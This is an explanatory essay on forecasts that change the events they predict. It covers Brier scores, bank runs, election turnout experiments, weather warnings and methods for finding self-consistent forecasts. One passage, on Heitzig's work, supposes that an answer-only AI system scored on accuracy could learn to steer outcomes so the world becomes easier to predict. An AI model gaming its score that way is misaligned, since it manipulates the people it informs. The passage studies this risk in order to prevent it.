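# Forecasting actors who react to the forecast

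## What it means for a forecast to change its target

Eclipses and tides take the same course whatever anyone predicts, but when an event depends on people, a published forecast can change what they do and so change the event. Philosophers and social scientists have studied this effect for about a century under several names. The term used here is reflexivity, meaning a two-way link in which the forecast affects the event and the event then determines whether the forecast was right.

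Forecasts with the same probability can differ in whether people's reactions affect the outcome. Suppose a weather service gives a 60% chance of a storm crossing a stretch of coast on Thursday. Residents, shipowners and insurers can board up windows, move ships or leave town, but nothing they do will shift the storm. If a newspaper gives a bank a 60% chance of failing this month, depositors who read it can withdraw their money, and if enough do so at once, the bank will fail even if its loans were sound. Regulators can also respond by lending the bank cash. If an intelligence service tells its government that a neighbouring state has a 60% chance of attacking, the government can call up reserves, ask allies for help or offer talks. The neighbour's leaders may learn of the forecast from a leak, or guess it when they see the reserves move, and they can then cancel the attack, bring it forward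 or shift it to another part of the border.

Even the storm forecast affects how many people drown, though it does not affect the storm's track.

### Probability, calibration and the Brier score

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, and a single outcome can rarely show that the forecast was wrong. If it stays dry after a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, 70% may still have been the right probability. Checking a forecaster's probabilities therefore takes many forecasts. The forecasts are calibrated if the probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen.

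Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, noted that meteorologists had argued for more than half a century over how to verify forecasts, largely because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. The Brier score, in its usual form, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

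Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on seven of them. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Each wet day adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each dry day adds (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, so the Brier score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. A second forecaster who gave 90% on all ten days would score 0.25, the same as always answering 50%. A third who gave 100% on the seven wet days and 0% on the three dry ones would score a perfect 0. The third is also calibrated, so calibration alone does not show whether a forecaster can distinguish wet days from dry ones. The Brier score depends on both calibration and this ability.

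The score also rewards honesty, because a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% gets the best expected score by reporting 70%. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. The guarantee assumes that the chance of rain stays the same whatever the forecaster reports.

### Reacting targets

That assumption fails for a reacting target, meaning a person, group, market or state whose behaviour changes because a forecast about it exists or because someone acts on that forecast. The target need not know about the forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of machine-learning models that affect what they predict, gives the example of a hospital model that estimates a patient's risk of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. Another hospital model flags patients who are likely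 to be readmitted soon after discharge. Staff follow up with those patients, and some who would have come back stay well.

The response function describes such effects by giving the true probability of an event for each forecast that might be published. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, write the relation as y = R(ŷ), where ŷ is the prediction, y is the outcome that follows from it, and R is the response function. For a yes-or-no event, both ŷ and y can be read as probabilities. The invented figures below show how the three opening examples might differ.

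| Event | True probability if no forecast is published | If 10% is published | If 50% is published | If 90% is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm crosses the coast | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Bank fails | 5% | 8% | 40% | 95% |
| Neighbour attacks | 60% | 70% | 45% | 15% |

The storm does not react to the forecast, so its probability is the same across the row. In the bank's row, publishing 90% raises the chance of failure from 5% to 95%. This forecast is self-fulfilling, meaning that it makes the event it predicts more likely. In the last row, publishing 90% leads the defender to mobilise and the attacker to reconsider, and the chance of attack falls to 15%. This forecast is self-defeating, meaning that it makes the event it predicts less likely. The 10% forecast in that row is also self-defeating, because it in effect predicts peace but makes peace less likely by letting the defender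 relax.

The Brier score can favor a harmful forecast over a helpful one. A forecaster who publishes a 90% chance that the bank will fail has an expected score of about 0.05, roughly the same as someone who knew the true 5% chance and kept quiet, even though the published forecast helped ruin a sound bank. A forecaster who publishes a 90% chance of the attack has a very poor expected score of about 0.69, but may have prevented a war.

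### Ordinary and adversarial reaction

Most people who react to a forecast have no interest in whether it comes true. Drivers who hear a forecast of a jam on the motorway take another road because they want to get home, and if enough of them do so, the jam never forms. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the opposite failure, in which a service predicts light traffic on a route and draws drivers onto it until the traffic is heavy. Both reactions are ordinary, and a forecaster who knows the drivers' habits might allow for them.

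A reaction is adversarial when someone who would gain from a wrong forecast acts to make it wrong. They can either change the event, as a general does who attacks in the north because the enemy expects him in the south, or change the evidence. Fybish and Susnjak describe a patient who knows that "high-risk" patients get extra care and exaggerates symptoms at the discharge interview to earn the label. Armies and governments also manipulate evidence to deceive, on a larger scale.

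The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani compared the first kind of adversary to an opponent in a game of matching coins who sees the forecaster's coin before choosing. The philosopher Yotam Harel formalizes this as a two-move game in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (2026). A scientist publishes a prediction of some quantity, and then an agent who controls that quantity sets its value. The scientist gets 1 point if the prediction is right, and the agent gets 1 point if it is wrong. Whatever the scientist publishes, the agent does better by choosing a different value, so no published prediction can be correct.

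Forecasting with probabilities gives the forecaster a little protection. An opponent who fully controls a yes-or-no event can make the forecast useless, but the forecaster can still hold their Brier score to 0.25 by publishing 50%.

Grunberg and Modigliani thought that cases where people have both the control and the motive to make a forecast fail had no empirical importance. Harel disagrees, and imagines wheat growers under a government price cap who deliberately grow less than the ministry's economist predicted. They lose money for a season in order to discredit him and get the cap raised. Harel suggests that some real shortages under price controls may have this cause, but grants that this would be hard to verify because firms would hide it. The mechanism is therefore plausible but undocumented. The motive is much easier to find in war, crime and competitive business, though people there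 usually have only partial control and changing a plan has drawbacks.

### From Morgenstern to Soros

The argument about whether such forecasts can succeed began in economics. In the 1920s the Harvard Economic Service sold business forecasts. The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern spent time at Harvard and in 1928 published a book arguing that economic theory and statistics could not, in principle, yield economic forecasts (quoted in Antholz 2006, *Geschichte der quantitativen Konjunkturprognose-Evaluation in Deutschland*). One of his reasons was that a widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (recounted in Friedman 2014, *Fortune Tellers*).

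Morgenstern illustrated the point with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty. Each tries to guess the other's next move, knows that the other is doing the same, and revises his guess, with no obvious place to stop. Morgenstern thought that adding more people made the problem worse. Grunberg and Modigliani argued in 1954 that a correct public forecast can still exist. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), they restated the difficulty from the forecaster's side. The forecaster corrects for the public's reaction, the public reacts to the corrected forecast, and so on without end.

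Morgenstern's analogy to Holmes and Moriarty proves less than he wanted. Holmes and Moriarty are enemies, and each loses if the other guesses right. Businessmen who read a forecast of a slump are mostly trying to protect their profits, and their reactions might be regular enough to predict.

The famous failures of the period don't show forecasts defeating themselves either. In early 1928 the Berlin institute for business-cycle research suggested that the coming years might be calmer. The Depression followed, but it would be odd to say that the hope of calm caused it. *Forecasting the Depression* (Fair, Shapiro and Dominguez, 1986) analysed the data that the Harvard service and its Yale rival Irving Fisher had at the time. Both had been systematically too optimistic, but nothing in their data showed the optimism to be unwarranted. The paper also retells a story, for which it finds only mild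 support in the data, that a Harvard forecaster, W. L. Crum, suppressed a gloomy forecast in the summer of 1929 because he feared its effect on the markets. If the story is true, Crum feared that publishing the forecast would make it come true, the reverse of Morgenstern's worry.

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave that worry its lasting name in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He defined such a prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false belief come true. (The definition above is wider, since it also covers a forecast that makes an already likely event more likely.) Merton illustrated the idea with a fictional bank, solvent and well run, that collapses in 1932 because depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent. He warned that the prophet would afterwards cite events as proof of having been right all along. In his main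 example, white trade unionists shut Black workers out of their unions on the ground that they were strikebreakers. Excluded from the unions and from many jobs, some Black workers had little choice but to take strikebreaking work, which the unionists took as confirmation. As a historical test, Merton pointed to industries where the unions had admitted Black workers, and where Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared.

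Merton mentioned the opposite case, which he called the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. In another of his examples, two nations believe that war between them is inevitable, so each arms against the other, and the arming helps to bring the war about. A forecast of attack could therefore make attack more likely, the reverse of the last row of the table. Whether it does depends on the two governments.

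Merton held that such effects occur only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. Philosophers took up both that claim and the definition. According to Harel, Roger Buck proposed in 1963 that a prediction is reflexive when it meets four conditions. Its truth would have been different had it been kept private instead of published, or published instead of kept private. Its publication or secrecy was necessary for people to hold the relevant beliefs. People believed it and acted on it, or would have done so. Something about its publication or the effects was abnormal or unexpected. In the stock example, an economist predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in price, growers believe him and plant other crops, and the glut does not occur.

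Adolf Grünbaum had already objected to Merton that machines can also make a prediction false by reacting to it. A computer predicts that a missile will miss and sends the prediction to the missile as new instructions, and the missile changes course and hits. Buck replied that the missile obeys orders and holds no beliefs, and remarked that the two of them were "talking past each other". Harel draws a point from the dispute that matters more to a working forecaster. He argues that what counts is whether anyone able to change the outcome comes to believe the forecast, whatever science it came from. For example, zoologists once expected the snow leopard to die out soon. Governments and conservation bodies acted, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature took the species off its endangered list.

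Harel also wants to replace Buck's question, what would have happened without publication, because nobody can observe the answer. He asks instead whether a theory predicted well before people believed it and badly afterwards because of their reaction. This is easier to check, but it still depends on an unobservable comparison. Wheat prices might have risen in the second period because of a drought, and ruling that out still requires asking what the price would have been if the growers had not reacted.

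The investor George Soros applied the idea to finance in writings from 1987 onward (listed in Beinhocker 2013), and did much to make "reflexivity" the name for it. He had in mind a continuous loop more than a single published forecast. Investors try both to understand a market and to profit from it, their trades move prices, and the new prices change what they believe. In *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle*, Soros (2014) partly accepted the complaint that this was obvious, but replied that economists had still ignored it in their search for universal laws. That is a little unfair, given the replies to Morgenstern. In *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, Polakow, Gebbie and Flint (2026) describe the gap more precisely. Standard finance already allows for self-limiting feedback, where a finding stops working once traders absorb it, but has much less room for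 the self-reinforcing kind seen in bubbles and bank runs.

### Impossible, or only harder?

The debate left open whether reaction makes prediction impossible or only more difficult. Harel's answer depends on the type of reaction. To isolate the effect, he assumes that the scientist could predict perfectly if the prediction stayed private. If people react predictably and don't want to falsify the forecast, a correct public prediction may or may not exist, so each case has to be examined. If they react by inventing something genuinely new, he thinks correct prediction is impossible. For example, physicists may rightly say that no existing technology can stop an asteroid, but an engineer alarmed by the forecast then builds something that can. If people aim to falsify the prediction, it cannot be correct, as in the game described earlier.

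His second case is doubtful as a point about reaction. He himself concedes that inventions upset forecasts whether or not a forecast prompted them. The case also concerns a flat statement that the asteroid will hit. A forecaster who gave 90%, leaving room for an invention nobody could yet describe, would not have been refuted. The adversarial case is harder to escape, but it requires an opponent who sees the forecast, controls the outcome and will accept a loss to spoil it. If any one of these conditions is missing, the result no longer follows. For many forecasts about voters, traders and governments, the answer therefore depends on the shape of the response function, which the forecaster seldom knows at the outset.

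## Checking whether the target reacts

A forecaster can often tell whether the response function is flat, as it is for the storm's track, without knowing the whole function. Four questions cover most of the check. They apply to one outcome at a time, because some outcomes of a storm or election react to forecasts and others do not.

1. Who will see the forecast? The answer includes anyone who acts on it, even if the target never hears of it, as when a hospital model's score reaches only the doctors.
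2. What would those people gain by changing course? They may want to escape harm, save money or embarrass the forecaster. People with nothing to gain will probably carry on as before.
3. Can they change course before the event? A government that needs three weeks to call up its reserves can do little with two days' notice.
4. Could the forecaster observe the change? Full shelters and empty roads are easy to see, but a general's second thoughts are not.

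If nobody who sees the forecast has both a reason and the time to change course, the forecaster can use the ordinary methods of weather forecasting. People can change course whether or not the forecaster can observe it. Being able to observe the change matters afterwards, for telling a bad forecast from a good one that people acted on.

| Event | Who could change it | Time to act | What the forecaster can observe |
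|---|---|---|---|
| A hurricane crosses the coast | Nobody | No amount is enough | The storm's track |
| The hurricane kills people there | Residents, officials, shipowners | Usually days | Evacuation orders, traffic, numbers in shelters |
| A river floods a town | Operators of a dam upstream | Hours to days | Reservoir levels |
| A candidate wins an election | Voters, donors, campaigns | Weeks | Turnout, but seldom why a person stayed at home |

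A forecast can change natural events too. If a dam's operators see a flood forecast and lower the reservoir in time, the water may never reach a town downstream.

### Weather as the baseline

The atmosphere does not read forecasts, and the physics that governed past storms will govern the next one.

Forecasters never know the exact state of the atmosphere, and small errors in the starting point grow as a simulation runs. An ensemble allows for this by running many simulations from slightly different starting points. On 1 July 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put an AI ensemble into operation beside its older physics-based system (ECMWF, 2025). The AI ensemble produces 51 forecasts at a time. If 36 of them show rain in a town on Thursday, the forecaster can start from a chance of about 70% and correct it for any known bias.

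An ensemble needs a term for the published forecast only if its target reacts to that forecast. A bank's depositors do, because the published number is one of the things that influence them. If a simulation of the depositors leaves the term out, the ensemble gives the chance that the bank would fail if the forecast stayed private.

Verification is just as direct, because the outcome arrives within days and the forecaster can compare it with the forecast. ECMWF tracks a set of headline scores from year to year, so it can see whether a new version of its model has helped. The same scores can rank rival methods. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that its AI system made errors 5 to 15% smaller than the physics-based system's for most variables up to 15 days ahead, though it tended to underestimate the intensity of tropical cyclones.

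The US National Hurricane Center also publishes checks of its own forecasts. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) covers the 2025 season, when three Atlantic hurricanes reached Category 5, the strongest class. The centre's forecasts of where Atlantic storms would go beat their 2020–2024 average at all lead times, according to *New Publication*, a summary from CIRA, a research institute at Colorado State University. Its forecasts of storm strength did worse because some storms intensified very quickly. NOAA, the centre's parent agency, found that the track forecast for Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica that October, was off by only 11 nautical miles (about 20 kilometres) four days before landfall.

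Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that by September 2026 Google DeepMind's AI model was leading the track forecasts for a second season, ahead of the centre's official forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. Storms don't react to forecasts, so the two can be compared without checking whether either one changed a storm's path. Comparing two forecasters of bank failures would be unfair if one had a million readers and the other had none, because the widely read forecasts could affect which banks fail.

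### Warnings that save lives

Deaths and damage do react to forecasts, and weather services increasingly forecast them. Traditionally, these services issue a warning when the weather is likely to cross a threshold, such as a certain wind speed. Impact-based forecasting also estimates the harm, based on the expected weather, the people and property in its path, and how vulnerable they are. For example, a gale does more harm when the trees are in leaf and the roads are full.

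Checking an impact forecast against the harm that followed can make a good warning look too pessimistic if people acted on it. Suppose a service issues ten flood warnings, each giving an 80% chance that someone in the valley will drown if nobody leaves. Suppose also that eight of the ten floods would in fact kill someone if everyone stayed. If everyone ignores the warnings, eight floods kill someone and the Brier score is 0.16. If most people leave and only one flood kills someone, the score is 0.58, far worse than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%.

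*The importance of Evaluation for Early Warnings* (2022), by a scientist at the Met Office, Britain's weather service, points out that when few impacts follow a warning, the warning may have been wrong or people may have protected themselves. A record of impacts alone cannot separate the two, so the paper suggests also collecting information on what people did. The Met Office already surveys the public after some events. In the area under its red warning for heat in July 2022, 97% of people knew of the warning and 91% found it useful. But an evaluator needs the share who changed their plans, which neither figure gives.

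An evaluator can avoid part of the problem by checking the hazard separately, for example whether the river rose as high as the service forecast. Damage to buildings is a useful middle case, because residents with a few minutes' notice can save themselves but can't do much for the roof. After an exceptionally violent tornado hit Joplin, Missouri, in May 2011, a branch of the US National Weather Service tried out tornado warnings with graded descriptions of the expected damage. Obermeier and Anderson, in *Verification and Analysis of Impact-Based Tornado Warnings*, related those descriptions to the Enhanced Fujita scale, which rates tornadoes by the damage they leave. Warnings affect that rating far less than they affect the death toll.

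The same distinction applies to false alarms. A tornado warning is a false alarm if no tornado comes, whatever residents do, but a warning of deaths that don't occur may have prevented them. A service that counted every such warning as a false alarm would be tempted to warn less often, and would cut back on warnings that worked. Real false alarms could also cause a reaction over time, if people who had fled for nothing several times stayed put the next time.

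*The influence of impact-based severe weather warnings on risk perceptions*, a 2015 survey experiment, gave half its participants a traditional warning of strong winds in an imaginary storm and the other half a warning that also described the likely impacts. Those who read about the impacts felt more threatened and understood the danger better, but they were no readier to act. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making*, a field experiment with real weather, also found that describing the impacts did not lead more people to change their behaviour. Warnings issued closer to the event did get a stronger response, perhaps because an imminent danger is more frightening. Earlier warnings therefore give people more time to act but may make them less inclined to start.

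Organisations can react on a larger scale than households. The Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre's *The Future of Forecasts* describes how four UN agencies and their Red Cross and Red Crescent partners worked with the government of Bangladesh to release money to at-risk communities before a monsoon flood peaked. These reactions are easier to allow for because the organisations write and approve their plans in advance, so an evaluator can look up what the forecast triggered and when.

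### Do election forecasts change turnout?

Voters see election forecasts for weeks and can easily stay at home. They may also have a reason to react. In a standard model of voting, a person votes if P × B + D > C, where P is the chance of casting the deciding vote, B is the benefit if the preferred side wins, D is the sense of duty and C is the cost of voting. A forecast that makes the result look certain lowers P, at least in the voter's mind.

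Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) ran the best-known experiments on the question, in *Projecting Confidence*. They particularly suspected forecasts that give a candidate's chance of winning instead of the expected share of the vote. A small lead in votes can mean a high chance of winning. If a poll average puts a candidate on 52%, with a standard error of 2 points, the candidate is one standard error above a tie and has about an 84% chance of winning the popular vote. Gelman (2020) uses this example in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* and recalls that newspapers used to call such a race a statistical dead heat.

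The first study tested beliefs by showing 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel an imaginary Senate race, with a projection that favoured or disfavoured a candidate who shared their views. Some saw a vote share between 45% and 55%, some saw the equivalent chance of winning, between 13% and 87%, and some saw both. On average, those who saw a 55% vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while those who saw the equivalent 87% chance of winning expected 64.6%, a landslide. About 9% of the people who saw only the chance of winning seem to have mistaken it for a vote share.

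The second study tested behaviour in a game played for money. Each of 1,171 participants began with $15 and played five rounds on one of two teams. Voting cost $1 and, according to the instructions, made a win more likely. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before each decision they saw their team's vote share and chance of winning, supposedly calculated from a poll of the players. In fact the researchers had drawn both numbers at random, so any link between the numbers and the voting had to come from players reacting to them.

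Players voted less as the chance of winning moved away from 50%. Compared with even odds, a 70% chance lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1) and a 90% chance by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2). Changes in the vote share had no detectable effect. Players seem to have judged loosely whether the contest was still open. They were not calculating their odds of casting the deciding vote. On the payoffs alone, voting made sense only if those odds were above 25%, and in a follow-up the reported size of the group, from about 32 to 512 players, made no difference.

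Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, objected that the experiments showed that people who saw probabilities were underconfident. Gelman wrote that he could not find the evidence for this, but it is in the first study. People who saw an 87% chance of winning put the candidate's chance at about 70% on average, and people who saw the equivalent vote share put it at about 60%. Seeing the chance of winning gave people a better idea of who would win but a worse idea of the margin. Whether it keeps them at home depends on which of these beliefs affects their decision to vote, and the first study's results don't settle that.

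Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen had found the same distortion of beliefs in their own experiments. They saw no significant effect on people's stated intention to vote, even after pooling four studies with 854 participants (p = 0.13). Westwood's team replied that intentions are a poor test. In their first study, 93% of people said they would vote, which left almost no room for a forecast to change the figure. Gelman thought the null result was too noisy to be conclusive and remained undecided about whether forecasts could swing an election.

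Field experiments on whether people vote more when they think a race is close have had mixed results. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) showed people polls that made a race look close or not close. People revised their beliefs, but their turnout did not change, and a much larger follow-up in the 2014 elections for state governors also found little relationship. In *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) phoned people in seven states and described a class of past contests as decided by few votes or by many. The message about few votes raised turnout more than an ordinary reminder did. Neither team told voters a candidate's chance of winning, so the effect that Westwood and colleagues measured in the game has not been tested directly in a real election.

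Yang, Cai and colleagues, in *Swaying the Public*, came closer to real conditions. They built a forecast website for the 2022 governor elections and recruited 1,327 people from 15 states. They reported a slight increase in people's intention to take part, but they asked about intentions only after people had seen a forecast, and everyone who stayed in the study saw one. The results can be used to compare four ways of drawing a forecast, but they are weak evidence of what would have happened without one.

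The strongest effect on actual votes comes from exit polls, a more extreme kind of forecast. Some French overseas territories used to vote after exit polls had already revealed the likely winner. A reform ended this, which let researchers estimate that voting late had lowered turnout by 12 percentage points, as Westwood and colleagues recount. An exit poll leaves much less doubt than a forecast published in October, so 12 points is probably near the upper limit of a forecast's effect on turnout.

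An election forecast that lowers turnout is self-defeating only if it keeps more of the favourite's supporters at home than the underdog's. The voting game showed no sign of this, since players on the weaker team dropped out too. Westwood and colleagues instead base their argument about the 2016 US presidential election on who saw the forecasts. The sites that published them had mostly left-leaning readers, and more than 30% of Democrats in a national survey expected an easy win. Hillary Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 points and Pennsylvania by 0.7, so a small difference in turnout between the parties could have mattered. That the forecasts caused such a difference remains a conjecture, as does the newer worry, reported in Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting*, that betting odds will discourage voters whose candidate looks likely to lose.

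### Withholding forecasts at random

The most reliable test for reaction is to publish a random subset of forecasts and see whether their events turn out differently from those in the unpublished forecasts. The forecaster first writes down every forecast and the rule for settling it, and only then tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes to the usual audience or stays in a sealed file. Once the outcomes are available, someone who does not know which forecasts were public settles them all.

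Take 200 comparable forecasts, each about a different firm failing, with an average probability of 40%. The forecaster publishes 100 and withholds 100. The event follows 40% of the withheld forecasts but only 25% of the published ones, a gap of 15 percentage points. Chance alone would produce some gap. Its typical size, the standard error, is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 100 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 100) ≈ 0.065,

or 6.5 points. The observed gap is about 2.3 standard errors, and if publication had no effect, a gap at least that large would arise only about 2% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 2 to 28 points. The forecasts almost certainly made failure less likely, but by how much is far from clear.

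The withheld forecasts also give a fair check on the forecaster's accuracy. They averaged 40% and came true 40% of the time, so on average they were right. The published 40% forecasts came true 25% of the time, so someone who saw only those would accuse the forecaster of exaggerating.

Even a well-run test measures only an average effect, so if publication caused some firms to fail and saved as many others, the gap would be zero and the forecaster would wrongly conclude that nobody reacts. Looking at high and low forecasts separately helps, but leaves fewer cases in each group. Small effects also take many forecasts to detect. If publication lowered the rate from 40% to 35%, the forecaster would need nearly 1,000 forecasts in each group to expect a result as clear as the one above.

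Leaks and spillovers can also spoil the comparison. If readers learn that one supplier is in trouble, they may pull out of competitors whose forecasts were withheld. When events are linked like this, the forecaster should toss one coin for a whole region or industry. Readers must also be unable to learn anything from a missing forecast. They will take it as a warning if they suspect that the forecaster holds back bad news, so they should know that publication depends on a coin toss.

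The test measures the effect of publishing a forecast compared with not publishing one, but it does not trace the whole response function. That would require publishing different numbers for comparable events, as the voting game did. Outside a laboratory, the forecaster would have to publish numbers they do not believe. A more honest experiment gives everyone the same forecast in different forms, such as a vote share for some people and a chance of winning for others.

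### When withholding is impossible or wrong

Forecasters should not test for a reaction by withholding a forecast that people need to stay safe, such as a hurricane warning, or one they have a legal or contractual duty to share. In other cases, there are too few events to test for a reaction. There is one US presidential election every four years, and Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood argue that society lacks the data even to tell which presidential forecasts are accurate (quoted in Gelman's *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts* (2024)). Detecting a reaction to those forecasts from results alone would be harder still. Attacks on a particular country are rarer than elections, and a warning that deters an attack leaves the same record as a false alarm.

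A forecasting service can often still randomise something without denying anyone a warning they would otherwise have had. It can warn everyone but randomise the wording, as the storm experiments did. It can also introduce a new kind of forecast to regions in random order, so that the regions still waiting for it serve as a comparison for those that have it.

An accidental error in a forecast can serve the same purpose as a coin flip. On election night in 2018, FiveThirtyEight's live forecast misread partial counts and briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of holding the House of Representatives. Republican odds on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50%, and US government bond yields jumped by 2 to 4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Westwood and colleagues take this as evidence that forecasts move markets. The evidence is suggestive because the forecast was wrong and little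 else was happening, but traders could see the same partial counts and may have misread them on their own.

Before-and-after comparisons are weaker evidence. An investor can check whether a trading signal earned less after its discoverer published it, and a forecaster can check whether accuracy fell as the audience grew, but anything else that changed in the meantime could explain the difference. Survey results can also have other explanations. In American surveys from 1952 to 2016, people who expected one candidate to win easily were about 2.5% less likely to vote than those who expected a close race. They may have voted less because they cared less about the race, and the statistical controls that Westwood and colleagues used can only partly rule that out.

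When there is no comparison group, the best evidence is often a record of what people did. If a bank's depositors withdrew money in the hours after the forecast appeared, and many of them mentioned it when asked, a reaction is likely. The forecaster should decide what to look for before publishing, because someone who expects a reaction can see one in almost any later event. Finding no trace of a reaction is less informative than finding one. If people have the motive and time to react and can hide it, it is safer to assume that the forecast changes the outcome.

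## Finding a forecast that holds after it is published

Morgenstern objected that if forecasters corrected a forecast for people's reaction to it, people would then react to the correction. Two replies appeared in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* dealt with prices, and Herbert Simon's reply dealt with elections, where a forecast may draw voters towards the leading candidate (the bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (the underdog effect). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that both papers rest on the same idea. If the response function is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the true probability jump, at least one forecast equals the probability it produces. That forecast is self-consistent, meaning it is still correct after people react to it.

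### Why a self-consistent forecast exists

For a single probability, a drawing is enough to prove this. The bottom edge of a square gives the published forecast, from 0 to 100%, and the left edge gives the true probability that results. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right corner. The response function starts somewhere on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends somewhere on the right edge, on or below it. If the line can be drawn without lifting the pencil, it must touch the diagonal, and the forecast is self-consistent wherever it does. The storm's flat line crosses at 60%, which is the ordinary forecast.

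Simon's case works the same way with vote shares. Suppose a candidate would get 52% if nobody published a forecast, and the bandwagon effect adds 0.2 points for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50%. Publishing 52% would raise the candidate's share to 52.4%. Publishing 52.5% would raise it to 52 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 52.5%, so that forecast holds. If an underdog effect of the same size replaced the bandwagon effect, the forecast that holds would be about 51.7%. A pollster would struggle to choose between these figures. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues) notes that published studies disagree about how strong the two effects are.

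### Finding it by correction

The drawing proves that a self-consistent forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. Suppose a health ministry forecasts the probability that a hospital will run out of beds in January. The managers open more beds when the forecast is higher, and the true probability of running out is 0.8 − 0.5p, where p is the published forecast. A self-consistent forecast satisfies p = 0.8 − 0.5p, so p = 0.8 / 1.5, or about 0.533. If the ministry publishes 53%, the managers open enough beds to bring the true probability to about 53%.

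Morgenstern's endless correction also leads to the forecast that holds, 0.533. The forecaster starts with 0.8, the probability if the managers do nothing. Publishing 0.8 would lower the true probability to 0.4, publishing 0.4 would raise it to 0.6, and the next figures are 0.5 and 0.55. Each percentage point added to the forecast takes half a point off the probability, so each guess is on the opposite side of 0.533 from the one before and half as far away. The corrections never end, but after six of them the forecast is within half a point of 0.533.

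Correction fails if the managers overreact. If publishing a forecast of p makes the true probability 1 − 1.2p, or zero when that is negative, the self-consistent forecast is 1 / 2.2, or about 0.4545. A forecaster who starts at 0.5, less than 0.05 away, gets 0.4, then 0.52, 0.376 and 0.549. Each forecast is 1.2 times as far from 0.4545 as the one before, until after about a dozen corrections the forecast alternates between 0 and 1.

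Smaller steps solve this. If the forecaster moves only halfway towards each new figure, the forecast goes from 50% to 45% and then to 45.5%, which is close enough in practice. The forecaster can also repeatedly halve the range. If publishing 50% would produce a probability below 50%, a self-consistent forecast lies somewhere below 50%, so the forecaster tries 25% next. Seven trials narrow the range to less than one percentage point.

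A forecaster who already knows the response function can do all this on paper. One who doesn't has to publish a real forecast for each trial, and one January shows only whether the beds ran out, not how likely that was. Measuring the true probability that follows a given forecast with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 100 comparable cases. A forecaster with fewer cases can ask the managers beforehand how many beds they would open at forecasts of 20%, 50% and 80%, and sketch the response function from their answers.

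### When several forecasts would come true

In the opening table, the bank's chance of failing was below the published forecast at 10% and 50%, but above it at 90%. If the line through these points is continuous, it crosses the diagonal at least three times: below 10%, between 50% and 90%, and above 90%. A forecaster could accurately publish the figure at a crossing below 10%, and the bank would probably survive, or the figure at a crossing above 90%, and it would probably fail.

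Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks an AI system how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, so announcing 0.1 would make 0.1 correct, and announcing 0.9 would make 0.9 correct. Announcing 0.8 would also work, but only precariously. Whichever number the system gives, it makes a decision about her company that she never asked for. Heitzig is concerned about proposals to make AI safe by building systems that only answer questions. If such a system is scored on accuracy, it could learn to pick answers that make the world easier to predict.

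He proposes removing the choice by having the system report a range built by a fixed rule. The range starts at the probability if the system gives no answer. The system then adds the probabilities that would result if people acted on any part of the range so far, and repeats this until nothing new appears. Suppose the bank's line rises straight from 5% at a forecast of zero to 8% at a forecast of 10%, and depositors react to a range as they would to its highest figure. The reported range would then be about 5% to 7%, which excludes the panic.

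The rule leaves the system no discretion, but it favours whatever would have happened without a forecast. That suits a sound bank, whereas a start-up that would fail without encouragement gets a discouraging forecast, even if an encouraging one would also have come true. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-consistent number, but for the bank its range would run from 5% or less to over 90%, which would give depositors almost no information and might frighten them. Both versions also require the system to know how people would react to every range it might report.

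The shape of the reaction shows which of these problems to expect.

| If the forecast rises by one point, the event becomes | Self-consistent forecasts | Result of repeated full correction |
|---|---|---|
| Less likely, by under a point | One | Reaches it |
| Less likely, by over a point | One | Swings ever wider |
| Less likely, with a sudden drop somewhere | One or none | Can alternate for ever |
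| More likely, by under a point | One | Reaches it |
| More likely, by over a point in places | One or several | Reaches one, depending on the starting point |

### Reactions that jump

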